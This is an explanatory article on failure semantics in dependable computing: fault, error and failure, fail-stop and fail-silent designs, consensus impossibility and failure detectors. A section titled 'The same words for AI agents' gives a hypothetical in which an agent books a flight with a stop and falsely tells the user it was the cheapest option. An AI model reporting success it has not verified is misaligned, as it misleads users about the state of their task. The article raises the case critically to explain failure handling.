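# Fail-stop, fail-silent and fail-fast: how systems should fail, and what that asks of AI agents

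## What a failure is and how failures are sorted

Fail-stop, fail-silent and fail-fast are terms from dependable computing, the part of computer engineering concerned with whether people can justifiably rely on a machine or program. Each term describes how a component fails. A fail-stop component halts before anyone can see a wrong result, and other components can detect that it has halted. A fail-silent component delivers either correct output or none. A fail-fast component checks itself while it runs and, on the first error, signals a failure and stops. All three reflect the idea that a component that stops usually does less harm than one that continues with wrong data, because people and other machines can notice the stop and work around it.

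Engineers developed these ideas for processors, disks and networks. The ideas are now relevant to AI agents too, because an agent can go wrong partway through a task and still report success. Whether the old norms fit agents depends on what counts as a failure, and dependable computing has precise terms for that.

### Fault, error, failure

Most of the definitions come from the 2004 paper *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing*, by Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues. A system's *service* is its behaviour as its users perceive it, whether they are people or other machines. Service is correct when it implements the system's function, which is what the system is intended to do. A *failure* is an event in which service departs from correct service. An *error* is a part of the system's state that may lead to a failure. A *fault* is the known or supposed cause of an error.

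Suppose a program monitors a vaccine refrigerator that must stay between 2 and 8 °C. A sensor sends a reading every minute, and once an hour the program adds up the readings, divides the sum by 60 and shows the average on a screen. It should divide by the number of readings that arrived, and this programming mistake is the fault. The fault can stay *dormant* for months, because all 60 readings usually arrive, making 60 the right divisor. One night the refrigerator warms to 10 °C and, in the same hour, a loose cable blocks 15 readings. The sum is 45 × 10 = 450, and dividing it by 60 gives 7.5. The fault is now *active*, and the error is the 7.5 in the computer's memory where 10 belongs. Nobody outside the machine has received a wrong value yet. The failure occurs when 7.5 appears on the screen and the pharmacist reads a temperature inside the safe range.

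Many errors never cause a failure. If the screen happened to be switched off during that hour, the next hour's average, computed from a full 60 readings, would overwrite the 7.5 before anyone saw it. A second sensor with its own correct program might also keep the bad figure off the screen. When an error does cause a failure, the chain can continue in the next system. Suppose the pharmacy's stock database copies the hourly average and marks the vaccines as usable. The monitor's failure is then a fault for the database, the "usable" entry is a new error, and the database's failure affects a patient who receives a spoiled dose. Whether something counts as a fault or a failure therefore depends on where one draws the boundary of the system. The loose cable is an external fault, and it could do harm only because the program already contained an internal fault, which the taxonomy calls a vulnerability.

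Mistakes like the programmer's are common causes of failure. *Dependability and its Threats*, a set of slides by Avizienis, Laprie and Randell, gives rough shares from the early 2000s for non-malicious faults. In computer systems such as transaction servers, development faults caused about 60% of failures, people's interactions with the running system about 20%, and internal physical breakdown and physical interference about 10% each. In larger controlled systems such as commercial aircraft and the telephone network, human interaction caused the largest share, 40 to 50%, although according to the slides these cases often trace back to development faults. A designer who guards only against broken hardware therefore misses the causes of most failures.

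Under these definitions, stopping is itself a failure unless someone with the authority to order the stop has done so. The taxonomy classifies the absence of service as incorrect service, so a monitor whose screen goes blank after a missing reading has failed. Fail-stop and related terms therefore describe which failures a designer prefers.

The other is that failure is judged against the system's function, which the written specification only describes. Suppose the refrigerator spends 50 minutes at 4 °C and ten minutes at 16 °C. The true hourly average is 6 °C, the program shows 6 °C as its specification requires, and the vaccines may be ruined. Under the taxonomy, the service has failed and the fault is in the specification. People may recognise such a failure only afterwards, from its consequences, and Avižienis and colleagues concede that failures "can be subjective and disputable". This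 matters little for a processor that multiplies two numbers, but a good deal for a system whose task is given as a sentence in English.

### Four viewpoints on a failure

The taxonomy describes every failure from four viewpoints: its domain, its detectability, its consistency and its consequences.

The *domain* of a failure is what is wrong with the service. In a content failure the delivered information is wrong, as with 7.5 on the screen. In a timing failure the information comes too early or too late, such as a correct average for nine o'clock that appears at noon. When content and timing are both wrong, the failure is either a *halt* or *erratic*. In a halt the output stops changing, so users can no longer perceive any activity. A halt with no output is a *silence*. In an erratic failure, which engineers call babbling when it happens in networks, the output keeps coming but makes no sense,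 like a screen that jumps between 3, 41 and −12 several times a second.

*Detectability* concerns whether the user is warned of a failure (a signaled failure) or not (an unsignaled one). The hardware or software that detects failures can itself fail, either by signaling a failure that has not happened (a false alarm) or by missing one that has. Suppose the programmer adds a check that lights a "monitor faulty" lamp whenever the average moves by more than 3 degrees from one hour to the next. Someone restocks the refrigerator with the door open, the true average rises from 4 to 8 °C, and the lamp comes on although the monitor is working correctly. On the night of the loose cable, the average goes from 6 °C to an incorrect 7.5 °C, and the lamp stays dark. A limit of 1 degree would have caught the error but caused many more false alarms. It would be better to check the number of readings, because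 only 45 arrived where 60 should have, and this check needs no temperature limit. Once it has detected the loss, the system could also offer a *degraded mode*, such as showing the latest single reading with a note that no average is available.

*Consistency* applies when a system has several users. If the pharmacist's screen and the head office's dashboard both show 7.5, the failure is consistent. If the pharmacist gets 7.5 while head office gets 10, it is inconsistent, or *Byzantine*. In an inconsistent failure, some users may even receive correct service. These failures are hard to notice because each person acts on a number that looks fine in isolation, and the problem shows only when they compare numbers. In distributed systems theory, "Byzantine" more broadly covers any behaviour, even if deliberately misleading.

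The taxonomy grades failures by their *consequences*, the harm they do in their surroundings. The scale runs from minor, where the harm is about as large as the benefit of correct service, to catastrophic, where it is orders of magnitude larger. Severity depends on where a program is used as well as on the program itself, so the same 7.5 on a refrigerator full of staff lunches would be minor. A *fail-safe* system is one whose failures are, to an acceptable extent, all minor. A *fail-operational* system continues to deliver its service after a fault. Aerospace specifications combine these requirements, so "FO/FS" means that a system must keep operating after one fault and fail safely after the next.

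### Failure semantics, from crash to arbitrary behaviour

Anyone who builds on a component needs to know how it will fail as well as what it does. A component's *failure semantics* is the set of ways its designers promise it will fail. No component keeps such a promise with certainty, and the taxonomy's definitions include the qualifier "to an acceptable extent". For example, a disk has omission semantics if wrong data are so rare that users can ignore the possibility and plan only for missing data.

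The usual ordering of these promises owes most to the computer scientist Flaviu Cristian. It runs from components that can only crash to components that can do anything. Applied to the refrigerator monitor, with another program that asks it for temperatures, it looks like this:

| Failure semantics | What the monitor may do | What the other program needs |
|---|---|---|
| Crash | Stop answering until someone restarts it | A time limit and a spare monitor |
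| Omission | Skip some answers and then carry on | A time limit and a repeated request |
| Timing | Give the right answer too early or too late | Numbered requests, so that it can discard stale answers |
| Wrong response | Give a wrong temperature, or store one | Three monitors and a vote |
| Arbitrary | Anything, including different answers to different users | A vote, plus a way for users to compare what each of them received |

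The demands in the right-hand column follow from the promises. If the monitor replies within five seconds or never, a program that has waited five seconds can send another request and treat the next reply as the answer to it. If replies can also be late, the reply to the nine o'clock request may arrive just after the program sends the ten o'clock request, and the program would record the nine o'clock temperature as the ten o'clock one. It therefore has to number its requests and discard any reply with an old number.

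Surviving wrong answers takes more copies of a component than surviving crashes. If temperature monitors give either a correct reading or none, two are enough to survive the loss of one, because the program can use whichever still responds. If monitors can also be wrong, one may report 7.5 and the other 10, and the program can't tell which is right, so it needs a third to break the tie. In general, surviving *k* failures takes *k* + 1 copies of a component that only crashes, and 2*k* + 1 copies of one that can return wrong values, provided the vote counter works properly.

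Cristian applied this pattern to protocols. *Atomic Broadcast* (Cristian, Aghili and colleagues, 1985) describes a family of protocols for keeping copies of the same data identical on several machines. They range from a simple protocol that tolerates only omissions to an elaborate one that tolerates any type of fault. Protocols that tolerate more types are more complex and take more resources to build and run. The 1995 version, *Atomic broadcast* (Cristian, Aghili and colleagues), arranges the protocols by "increasingly general failure classes". Its most general class is limited to Byzantine failures that can be detected by checking a message's authenticity.

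Textbook presentations differ in detail. The *Fault tolerance* notes from St. Olaf College list crash, omission, timing, response and Byzantine failures, much as in the table. *Failure modes in distributed systems* (Videla, 2013) orders failures as nested sets, with fail-stop innermost and Byzantine outermost. The nesting works well for crash, omission and timing failures. A crash is an omission of every answer from some moment on, and an omission is an answer that arrives infinitely late, so a program that copes with late answers also copes with missing ones. The nesting fails in at least two places. A monitor that crashes, loses its memory and restarts halfway through the hour may present an average of thirty minutes as an average of sixty, which is a wrong answer rather than an omission. Timing and response failures also don't nest, because a wrong answer can arrive on time and a late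 answer can be correct. The order is strict only if each promise is taken to permit everything above it in the table as well.

A component that is allowed fewer kinds of failure is easier to build on but harder to make. A processor that crashes instead of giving a wrong result may need a second processor that runs the same instructions, and circuitry that compares the two. A check at one level often leaves the next level with fewer kinds of failure to handle. When noise on a cable flips bits in a message, the receiving machine can use a checksum (a short number computed from the message's contents) to detect the damage and discard the message, so the software above it only has to deal with a missing message.

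Designing a system on the assumption that any component may behave arbitrarily is more likely to cover what actually happens. But Avižienis and colleagues warn that it also requires more redundancy and more complicated mechanisms, which can leave the whole system less dependable than a simpler design.

### Two senses of "silent"

The word "silent" is confusing because it has two nearly opposite uses. A fail-silent node sends nothing once it has failed. When programmers complain that a script "failed silently", they usually mean that it produced a wrong or incomplete result without any warning. In the taxonomy, the node's failure is a silence, while the script's is an unsignaled failure, often of content. The failure on the night of the loose cable was silent in the programmer's sense, since there was a number on the screen the whole time.

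The two senses can also coincide, which helps the confusion persist. Course notes from UNSW, the Australian university, define fail-silent with the words "clients do not know server has halted". Such a server has stopped sending output, but it counts as fail-silent under this definition because its halt is unannounced. Under the taxonomy's definition, a node that sends nothing is fail-silent whether or not an alarm reports the failure.

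Observers notice a node that sends nothing mostly because they expected something from it. Many services have no specified response time, including ordinary Unix processes and UDP, an internet protocol that doesn't guarantee delivery. Cristian and Fetzer (1999) point out that such services become "timed" in practice once a program or person that depends on them sets a timeout after which to treat them as failed. Silence is easy to interpret when output is due every minute. An observer learns nothing from silence when it is the normal state, which is why a smoke detector with a flat battery is dangerous. Many smoke detectors therefore chirp when the battery runs low, which turns an unsignaled failure into a signaled one.

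A thermometer whose electronics have stopped while its screen still shows the last reading, 5 °C, is harder to classify. In the taxonomy this is a halt, because the output no longer changes, but it is not silent, because the screen still shows a reading. Avižienis and colleagues call systems that fail with stuck output *fail-passive*. They also use "fail-stop" for any system whose failures are halts, so a thermometer that could fail only by freezing would qualify. It would not qualify in the stricter sense usual among designers of distributed systems, which also requires that others can detect the halt and read the component's saved state.

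The frozen display also shows that the effect of a halt depends on what users can see. While the refrigerator stays at 5 °C, the number on the screen is right, and one could argue that no failure has occurred yet, only an error that hasn't affected the service. When the temperature climbs to 10 °C, the service is no longer correct, but the screen doesn't change. A pharmacist glancing at it sees what a working display would have shown an hour earlier. For practical purposes, this halt is like a wrong value without a warning, and a blank screen would have been much better. A simple remedy is to show a ticking clock or the time of the last measurement beside the temperature. Anyone who knows the time can then tell from a fixed "03:12" that the display has halted. The case for stopping therefore rests mainly on whether users can tell that a component has halted, which is a separate question from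 whether it has.

### The same words for AI agents

An *agent* is a language model that acts in steps to carry out a task. A *tool* is a program or service that the agent calls, such as a search engine or a booking system. The *harness* is the ordinary code around the model, which runs those calls and returns their results.

People say "the agent failed" about very different events, which the terms fault, error and failure distinguish. Suppose a user asks an agent to book the cheapest direct flight to Lisbon. The airline's search tool loses its database connection and, because of a programming mistake, returns an empty list of flights instead of an error message. This is an unsignaled content failure of the tool. The harness correctly passes on the empty list, which is an external fault for the agent. If the model then writes "there are no direct flights" in its working notes, that sentence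 is an error. The error hasn't reached the user yet, and a search on another site could still correct it. The agent fails when it books a flight with a stop in Madrid and tells the user that this was the cheapest option available.

None of the three parts halted. The harness is ordinary code and may well crash another time, and a slow tool may time out; the classical remedies apply fairly directly to both. The model is harder to classify because its output is text, which can be wrong in any way, so without further checks it belongs near the bottom of Cristian's table. When an agent claims that a task is done and the state of the system shows otherwise, the user gets a wrong result along with an assurance that it is right. That is worse than the 7.5 on the pharmacist's screen, which came without an assurance. If the agent had replied that the flight search returned nothing and that it could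 not confirm the cheapest fare, it would still have failed to book the flight, but the user would have known to look elsewhere.

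## Fail-stop: halting before a wrong result can be seen

The strict sense of fail-stop goes back to Schlichting and Schneider's *Fail-Stop Processors* (1983), which proposed designing fault-tolerant systems around an idealised processor that halts on any internal failure, before the effects of that failure become visible. "Internal failure" here means roughly what the taxonomy calls a fault or an error inside the processor. A program that depends on such a processor only has to plan for the halt, rather than for every wrong output that a broken processor might send.

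### The three properties

A year later, Schneider, in *Byzantine Generals in Action*, set out the properties that make a processor fail-stop:

- *Halt on failure.* The processor halts instead of making a wrong change to its state that other processors would see.
- *Failure status.* Any processor can detect that another one has failed and has therefore halted.
- *Stable storage.* Part of the processor's storage survives every failure, and any other processor can always read it. The rest is volatile, which means that a failure wipes it and that other processors never have access to it.

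Recovery is then simple in outline. An application that needs *N* processors and must survive *f* failures runs on *N* + *f* of them. When one halts, the others detect this, read its stable storage and divide its work among themselves.

Suppose a mine has a processor that counts the people underground. A gate signals the processor each time someone enters or leaves, and repeats the signal until the processor has saved the new count. Another processor stands by to take over, and the rescue team relies on the count.

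Without halt on failure, a faulty processor may save a count of 7 while eight people are underground. If it then breaks down completely, the standby continues from the wrong number, and after an evacuation the count reaches 0 with one person still in the mine. Without failure status, the processor may halt at 7 and the standby may never take over, so the count stays at 7 while a whole shift goes in. If the standby takes over without confirmation that the original processor has halted, both may be running, leaving the mine with two counts that can differ. Without stable storage, the standby takes over at the right moment but has no number to start from, because the gate reports only changes.

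Stable storage is likely to be slow and expensive, so the programmer still has to write a program that uses it rarely but saves enough there for another processor to continue the task. A program that saved the count once an hour would use very little stable storage, but the gate would have to keep an hour of signals for the standby.

Schneider's three properties are stricter than the 2004 definition by Avižienis and colleagues, which requires only that a system fail by halting and allows a few exceptions. A processor can meet the 2004 definition without having all three properties, so a designer who reads "fail-stop" in a specification still has to find out how the surviving machines will detect a halt.

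### Building a fail-stop processor from ordinary ones

Real processors have none of the three properties, and according to Schneider most do not even approximate them well. His construction therefore connects several ordinary processors, which may fail in any way, so that the group behaves like a single fail-stop processor unless *k* + 1 or more failures occur inside it. He calls such a group a *k-fail-stop processor*.

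The group runs *k* + 1 *program processes*, each on its own processor, and all of them run the same application. It also runs 2*k* + 1 *storage processes*, again on separate processors, and each of these keeps a full copy of the group's stable storage. A program process can't change the stored data itself. It can only send requests to the storage processes. Other groups see nothing of this group except its stable storage, so a wrong result can get out only through a write request, and the storage processes check every one:

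1. Each program process sends its write request to all the storage processes, with a time stamp from its own clock. It uses a Byzantine agreement protocol, which ensures that all working storage processes end up with the same request even if a faulty sender gave them different ones.
2. After the first request with a given time stamp arrives, each storage process waits for a fixed period, long enough for the matching requests of all working program processes to arrive.
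3. If it then has exactly one write request from each of the *k* + 1 program processes, and all of them are identical, it changes its copy.
4. If a request is missing or differs from the others, it sets a stored variable called *failed* to true and sends a halt message to every program process. From then on it accepts no more writes. A program process halts once it has received halt messages from at least *k* + 1 storage processes.

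To read, a processor asks all the storage processes and uses the value that at least *k* + 1 of them return. Processors in other groups can do this too, before or after a halt. They can also read *failed*, which is how the construction provides failure status.

The two kinds of process are needed in different numbers because they have different jobs. The program processes only have to reveal that something is wrong. If at most *k* of the *k* + 1 are faulty, at least one is working, so they can never all agree on a wrong value. The storage processes have to deliver the right value even after *k* of them have failed, so a majority must still be working.

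With *k* = 1, there are two program processes, A and B, and three storage processes. Seven people are underground, the stored count is 7, and an eighth person goes in. A adds one and requests a write of 8. B has a fault, misses the addition and requests a write of 7. Each storage process waits, finds that the two requests differ, leaves the count at 7, sets *failed* to true and sends halt messages to A and B. Both stop, even though A was right, because the requests don't show which one is wrong. The standby group reads *failed*, then reads the count of 7, which was correct until the eighth person went in. The gate is still repeating its signal, so the standby adds one and saves 8.

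A single faulty storage process does no damage. If it returns a count of 95, the reader still gets 7 from the other two, and if it sends a false halt message, A and B carry on because they halt only after receiving two. The agreement protocol handles the case where B asks one storage process to write 8 and another to write 7. Without agreement, one storage process would see two matching requests and change its copy, while another would see a mismatch and declare a failure, so the copies would no longer be identical.

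This check detects an error in B's memory only once it affects a write, so the group may keep running for some time after the error occurs. The definition allows this because it concerns only errors that others would see. The check covers only what passes through stable storage. If A could open a ventilation valve directly, a wrong command would reach the valve before any comparison took place. The comparison also misses mistakes in the program itself, because every program process runs the same code. If the refrigerator monitor that always divides by 60 ran on such a group, both copies would try to write 7.5 and the storage processes would store it. The construction doesn't protect against development faults like this one, which are a common cause of failure.

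### What it costs

An application that needs *N* processors must have *N* + *k* of these groups to survive *k* failures. For the naive arrangement, in which every process has its own processor, Schneider gives the total as (*N* + *k*)(3*k* + 1), or 20 processors for *N* = 4 and *k* = 1. This appears to be a slip, because each group has *k* + 1 program processors and 2*k* + 1 storage processors, which add up to 3*k* + 2. The example would then need five groups of two program processors and three storage processors, or 25 processors in total.

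Most of the storage processors would have little to do, since programs for fail-stop processors use stable storage as seldom as possible. One processor can therefore run storage processes for several groups. If it can serve *S* groups without delaying them, the total is

(*N* + *k*)(*k* + 1) + ⌈(*N* + *k*)/*S*⌉(2*k* + 1),

where the brackets ⌈ ⌉ mean rounding up. With *N* = 4, *k* = 1 and *S* = 2, this is 10 + 3 × 3 = 19 processors. With *S* = 5, a single set of three storage processors serves all five groups, and the total is 10 + 3 = 13. Sharing means that one broken storage processor affects every group at once, but each group still has at least *k* + 1 working copies after *k* failures, so none of them halts or loses data. Program processors can't be shared in the same way, because one failure might then halt two groups.

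The older alternative is the *state machine approach*, in which every program runs on 2*k* + 1 processors that vote on the output. It takes *N*(2*k* + 1) processors, or 12 in the same example, one fewer than the smallest fail-stop arrangement. With *k* = 1 and a single shared set of storage processors, fail-stop takes 2*N* + 5 processors and voting takes 3*N*, so fail-stop needs fewer processors from *N* = 6 upwards, as long as three storage processors can handle the load. At *N* = 20 the totals are 45 and 60.

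Processor counts don't reflect some disadvantages of fail-stop systems. A fail-stop system needs time to move a task from a halted group to another, which may rule it out for applications with tight deadlines. Voting hides the failure, so the application doesn't pause. A fail-stop system also runs the agreement protocol for each access to stable storage, while a voting system needs it only when reading inputs. Programmers of a fail-stop system also have to write recovery procedures and decide what to save, which voting doesn't require.

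A halt also takes working processors out of service, such as A in the mine. Schneider proposes testing the processors of a halted group and returning those that pass to a pool from which new groups can form. Otherwise, each failure would permanently remove *k* + 1 program processors from service, although probably only one of them is broken.

Any fail-stop processor built from real hardware is an approximation, because it has a finite number of parts that detect errors, and enough failures can disable all of them. If A and B both wrongly request to write 7, the storage processes cannot detect the error. Adding processors makes this less likely. Suppose each processor has a 1 in 10,000 chance of failing in a given hour, independently of the others. A group with *k* = 1 has five processors and ten possible pairs, so the chance of two failures in the same hour is about 10 × 10⁻⁸, or one in ten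 million. A group with *k* = 2 has eight processors and 56 possible triples, so the chance of three failures is about 6 in 100 billion. The real chances would be much higher if a power surge could damage several processors together.

Schneider considers the construction "perhaps too expensive for all but the most demanding applications". Cheaper approximations, for instance, use an ordinary disk as stable storage or send the outputs of duplicated processors to a voter. They rely on engineering data about how components usually fail, while his design makes no assumption about how they fail.

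### Halted or only slow

In Schneider's construction, detecting a halt only requires reading *failed*, because the design assumes synchronised clocks and a known limit on how long a message takes. In *asynchronous* systems, which have no such limits, messages can take arbitrarily long, clocks can drift, and a processor may take any amount of time over a single step. Chandra and Toueg point out in *Unreliable Failure Detectors for Reliable Distributed Systems* that unexpected workloads can cause this kind of behaviour in practice, so assumptions about timing hold at best with some probability.

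Suppose the mine's main processor sends a message to the standby every second, and the messages stop. After five seconds, the processor may have halted, or it may still be counting while the network is congested. The standby has the same evidence either way. Waiting another minute makes a halt more likely but doesn't prove it, because a slow machine can be delayed for any length of time. Schneider warns that timeouts are dangerous unless the clocks are synchronised, since two processors may otherwise disagree about whether a third has halted. If it hasn't, the consequences can be disastrous.

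*Impossibility of Distributed Consensus with One Faulty Process* (Fischer, Lynch and Paterson, 1985) shows how this uncertainty affects the *consensus* problem, in which several processes each start with a 0 or a 1 and have to agree on one of the two values. Databases face a version of this problem when several machines must all save a transaction or all discard it. The proof assumes that the network delivers every message correctly and exactly once, though possibly late and out of order, and that at most one process dies. It requires only that some process eventually decides, that no two processes decide differently, and that both values are possible outcomes. Even so, every protocol for an asynchronous system has a possible run in which no process ever decides.

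The proof tracks whether the outcome of a run is still open, meaning that both 0 and 1 can still result. It first shows that at least one starting position is open. If none were, some starting positions would lead only to 0 and others only to 1. Changing the initial values one process at a time would then produce two starting positions that differ only in the value of one process, P, but lead to different outcomes. But the protocol has to reach a decision even if P is dead from the beginning, and then the other processes behave identically in both cases, so the outcomes would have to be the same, which is a contradiction.

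The proof next shows that an open position can always stay open, because any waiting message can be delivered, perhaps after some others, in a way that leaves both outcomes possible. Otherwise, at some point the result would depend on whether that message arrived just before or just after some other step. If the two steps belong to different processes, their order makes no difference. If both belong to one process, P, the others must be able to decide without it, because it may have died. But P may only be slow, and its next steps could still lead to either outcome, so the others can't have decided after all.

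Repeating this step forever, while delivering the oldest messages first, gives a run in which no process reaches a decision, even though every message arrives and every process keeps working. The protocol gets stuck because it has to allow for a crash that it can't distinguish from a delay.

Fischer and colleagues left open that consensus could be solved in practice. They saw the result as a reason to use more realistic assumptions about timing, or to demand less, such as a decision with probability 1 instead of in every possible run. They also gave a protocol that works without any timing assumptions if a majority of processes are alive at the start and none dies later, so the result depends on a process dying partway through.

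The result implies that fail-stop is impossible in an asynchronous system. *Simulating Fail-Stop in Asynchronous Distributed Systems* (Sabel and Marzullo, 1994) reduced the fail-stop model to two conditions. Every surviving process eventually detects each crash, and no process detects a crash that hasn't happened. With this perfect detection, consensus is solvable. Each process sends its value to the others and waits until it has received either a message from or a crash report about each of them, so it never waits forever and never ignores a process that is still running. After enough rounds of passing the values on, all survivors have the same list and can pick the first value on it. Since Fischer and colleagues had shown that consensus is impossible in an asynchronous system, perfect detection must be impossible there too.

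### Working with imperfect detection

One solution is to make any process that is falsely reported as crashed actually crash. Sabel and Marzullo use leader election to show why false reports matter. Each process keeps a list of all processes in numerical order, removes any whose crash it detects, and becomes leader when it is first on its own list. With perfect detection, there is never more than one leader. If process 2 falsely detects that process 1 has crashed, both act as leader.

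In Sabel and Marzullo's *simulated fail-stop*, a process must eventually crash if any other process has reported it as crashed, even if the report was wrong. Further rules restrict the order in which processes receive information, so that the order doesn't expose the mistake. For example, once process 2 has reported the crash of process 1, no process receives a later message from process 2 until it has also registered that crash. Sabel and Marzullo prove that no process inside such a system can distinguish it from a true fail-stop system.

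For a short time there may be two leaders, which an outside observer could notice but no process can detect. The overlap is harmless if leaders only exchange messages with the other processes. But if each leader can also open a ventilation valve in the mine, both may do so. With this method, a healthy machine also has to stop whenever a network delay makes it seem to have failed. Isis, a toolkit for distributed programs, worked this way.

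Chandra and Toueg instead let detectors make mistakes and correct them. In their model, each process has a *failure detector*, a module that lists the processes it currently suspects of having crashed. A detector may remove a process it listed by mistake, and two detectors may have different lists at the same moment. Detectors are judged by what they guarantee over time.

*Completeness* requires a detector to find crashes. Under strong completeness, every crashed process is eventually on the list of every working process permanently, and under weak completeness, on the list of at least one. Completeness alone is not useful, because a detector that always suspects every process satisfies it. *Accuracy* limits false suspicions. Under strong accuracy, no process is on any list before it crashes, while weak accuracy requires only that at least one working process is never on any list. Each accuracy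 condition also has an "eventual" version, which needs to hold only from some moment on. Combining the two kinds of completeness with the four kinds of accuracy gives eight classes of detector.

The eight classes reduce to four, because processes can turn weak completeness into strong completeness by exchanging their lists. Each process regularly sends its list to all the others. The receiver adds those names to its own list and removes the sender, which was alive when it sent the message. A crashed process sends no more messages, so its name eventually spreads to every running process's list and stays there.

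Fail-stop requires a perfect failure detector, meaning one with strong completeness and strong accuracy. Chandra and Toueg proved that consensus needs far less, and that the weakest of the eight classes is enough if a majority of processes don't crash. That class combines weak completeness with eventual weak accuracy. Eventual weak accuracy requires only that, from some moment on, there is at least one working process that no other working process suspects. The detectors may keep wrongly suspecting all the other working processes.

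This kind of detector can be built with timeouts. Every process regularly sends a message that it is alive. If the standby in the mine receives no message from the main processor for two seconds, it adds that processor to its list. If a message arrives after three seconds, the standby removes the processor from the list and allows four seconds next time. In a fully asynchronous system, the standby can keep making this mistake forever, since delays may outgrow every timeout. In many practical systems, delays have an upper limit, which the timeout eventually exceeds. Longer timeouts slow detection, because a standby that waits thirty seconds for a message also takes thirty seconds to react to a real crash.

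Chandra and Toueg designed their algorithms so that errors by the failure detector can compromise *liveness* but not *safety*. The processes may fail to reach a decision, but they never reach different ones. A wrongly suspected process remains a full participant and must still receive the same messages in the same order as the others. This seems to be the better arrangement where two leaders would do serious harm and a delay would not. In the mine, a new count would become official only after a majority of processors had accepted it, so a standby that took over too early could cause a delay but couldn't produce a rival count.

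### Fail-stop and crash

Writers often use "fail-stop" and "crash" interchangeably, although the two make different promises. A component with crash semantics works correctly until it halts. That assumes what Schneider's construction goes to so much trouble to achieve, namely that no wrong result gets out before the halt. It says nothing about whether others can detect the halt or what they can read afterwards. The definitions compare as follows:

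| Term and source | How the component fails | Can others detect the halt? | Is its saved state readable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crash, UNSW | Correct until it halts | Not promised | Not promised |
| Fail-stop, UNSW | Halts | Yes, its clients can | Not promised |
| Fail-stop, Sabel and Marzullo | Crashes permanently | Yes, eventually and without false reports | Not promised |
| Fail-stop, Schneider | Halts before a wrong result is visible | Yes, any processor can | Yes |
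| Fail-stop, Avižienis and colleagues | Halts only, to an acceptable extent | Not promised | Not promised |

The entries in the third column can determine whether a problem is solvable. Fischer and colleagues showed that consensus cannot be guaranteed in an asynchronous system where processes can crash without notice. If the survivors can reliably detect crashes, consensus is possible as long as one process survives. A protocol proven correct for fail-stop processors can therefore go wrong on machines that crash without notice, even if none ever produces a wrong value.

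The fourth column matters when a crashed machine comes back. Many classic protocols assume that a process is either running or permanently down. But real systems run for a long time and need a way for crashed processes to rejoin, as Michael, Ports and colleagues (2016) note in *Providing Stable Storage for the Diskless Crash-Recovery Failure Model*. Otherwise each crash reduces the number of further crashes the system can survive, and a group of three that can survive one crash can't survive a second. A process that rejoins without its saved state can also do harm. Suppose it voted for process 1 as leader, crashed, lost its memory and then voted for process 2 in the same election. Each vote would look valid to the process that received it, and both candidates could win a majority.

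## Fail-silent: a correct output or none

Many designers settle for only the first of Schneider's three properties, halting before a wrong result gets out. Powell (1991), in *Fail-Silent Hardware for Distributed Systems*, describes a fail-silent node as one that either works according to its specification or stops working. The definition doesn't require the node to announce its failure or leave readable data behind. Other machines detect the failure only when an expected message doesn't arrive.

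Suppose a car has no mechanical link between the brake pedal and the wheels. A computer at the pedal calculates the braking force, and a computer at each wheel requests this number and applies the brake. A message takes at most 2 milliseconds each way, and the pedal computer needs at most 3 milliseconds to answer. After 2 + 3 + 2 = 7 milliseconds without an answer, the wheel computer can conclude that something has failed. In *Matching Distributed System Models to Reality*, Powell (2004) points out that it can't conclude what has failed unless the network always delivers within its limit. Otherwise the request or the answer may have been lost while the pedal computer is working. Powell sees only one irrefutable way to justify such a guarantee: give each computer private lines that count as part of that computer. A cut line is then by definition a failure of the computer, so silence always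 means that the computer has failed.

### The self-checking pair

A common way to build a fail-silent node is the *self-checking pair*, which consists of two processors that do the same work and a comparator between them and the network. In the pedal computer it would work like this:

1. Both processors receive the same pedal reading. If each had its own sensor, two healthy sensors might give 41.2 and 41.3, and the results would differ although nothing was broken.
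2. Both run the same program on the reading, and each calculates a braking force.
3. The comparator checks the two results bit by bit. If they are identical, it lets one of them out.
4. If they differ, the comparator blocks the output and the whole node goes silent, including the healthy processor.

Schneider's smallest fail-stop group needs five processors and keeps a variable from which every other processor can learn of a failure. A self-checking pair needs two processors and a comparator, and the only sign that it has failed is missing output. Like Schneider's group, the pair cannot detect mistakes in the program.

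The comparator can break too. If it gets stuck at "identical", nobody notices while both processors work, but when one of them fails, a wrong braking force may go out to the wheels. The remedy is to test the comparator from time to time, for instance by feeding it two different numbers. In the NASA guidance *Failure-Tolerant Avionics for Crewed Space Systems*, Hodson, Loveless and colleagues (2024) ask designers of crewed spacecraft to describe how they find such hidden faults in the detection mechanisms.

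A self-checking pair also goes silent more often than a single processor fails, because one broken processor is enough to silence it. If each processor has a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing during a trip, the pair has a nearly 2 in 1,000 chance of going silent. A car with a single self-checking pedal computer would therefore lose its brakes about twice as often as a car with a single ordinary one, though it would hardly ever brake with the wrong force. In the terms of Hodson and colleagues, the pair has higher *integrity*, meaning its output is either correct or recognisably incorrect, but lower *availability*, the ability to provide the service at all.

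Spare nodes make up for this. Orion, the capsule NASA used for its Artemis II mission around the Moon, has four flight control modules. According to *Artemis II’s Fault-Tolerant Computer* (2026), each module is a self-checking pair, so eight processors run the flight software in parallel. An engineer quoted in A Learning Day's *Artemis II fault tolerance* (2026) claims that the capsule could lose three modules in 22 seconds and still fly safely on the last one. That module would still check itself, whereas if the modules were single processors that relied on voting, the last one would have nothing to compare its results with. The rocket that launches Orion does use voting, according to NASA's *There's A Traitor Among Us*.

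The designers of Delta-4, a European project of 1986 to 1991 for factory and business systems, wanted to use ordinary computers from different manufacturers, which may fail in any way. In one version, they therefore made only a small part of each node fail-silent. A self-checking controller connected each computer to the network and ran all the protocols for passing messages. A faulty computer could not disrupt these protocols, so the healthy computers still received the same messages in the same order. It could still calculate a wrong number, so important programs ran on several computers that compared their results. In the other version, the whole node had to be fail-silent.

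### The node that transmits at the wrong time

A comparator checks what a node sends but not when, and timing matters most where nodes share a cable. *The Fault Hypothesis for the Time-Triggered Architecture* (Kopetz, 2004) describes a design for aircraft, cars and trains in which each node transmits in its own slot of a fixed timetable. Receivers know when each message is due and don't need to request it, so they can easily notice silence. But a node with a faulty clock can transmit in other nodes' slots and ruin their messages. If it transmits continuously, no message gets through, so spare nodes on the same cable are useless.

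A *guardian*, a separate device with its own copy of the timetable, prevents this by connecting a node to the network only during that node's slot. Kopetz insists that the guardian must fail independently of the node. If the two share a chip, they also share a power supply, a clock, a manufacturing process and a small physical space, so one fault may disable both. If the node's clock were faulty, a guardian relying on it would open the connection at the wrong time. Kopetz therefore treats a whole chip as a single unit that can fail in any way, and puts the guardian in the central switch through which all messages pass.

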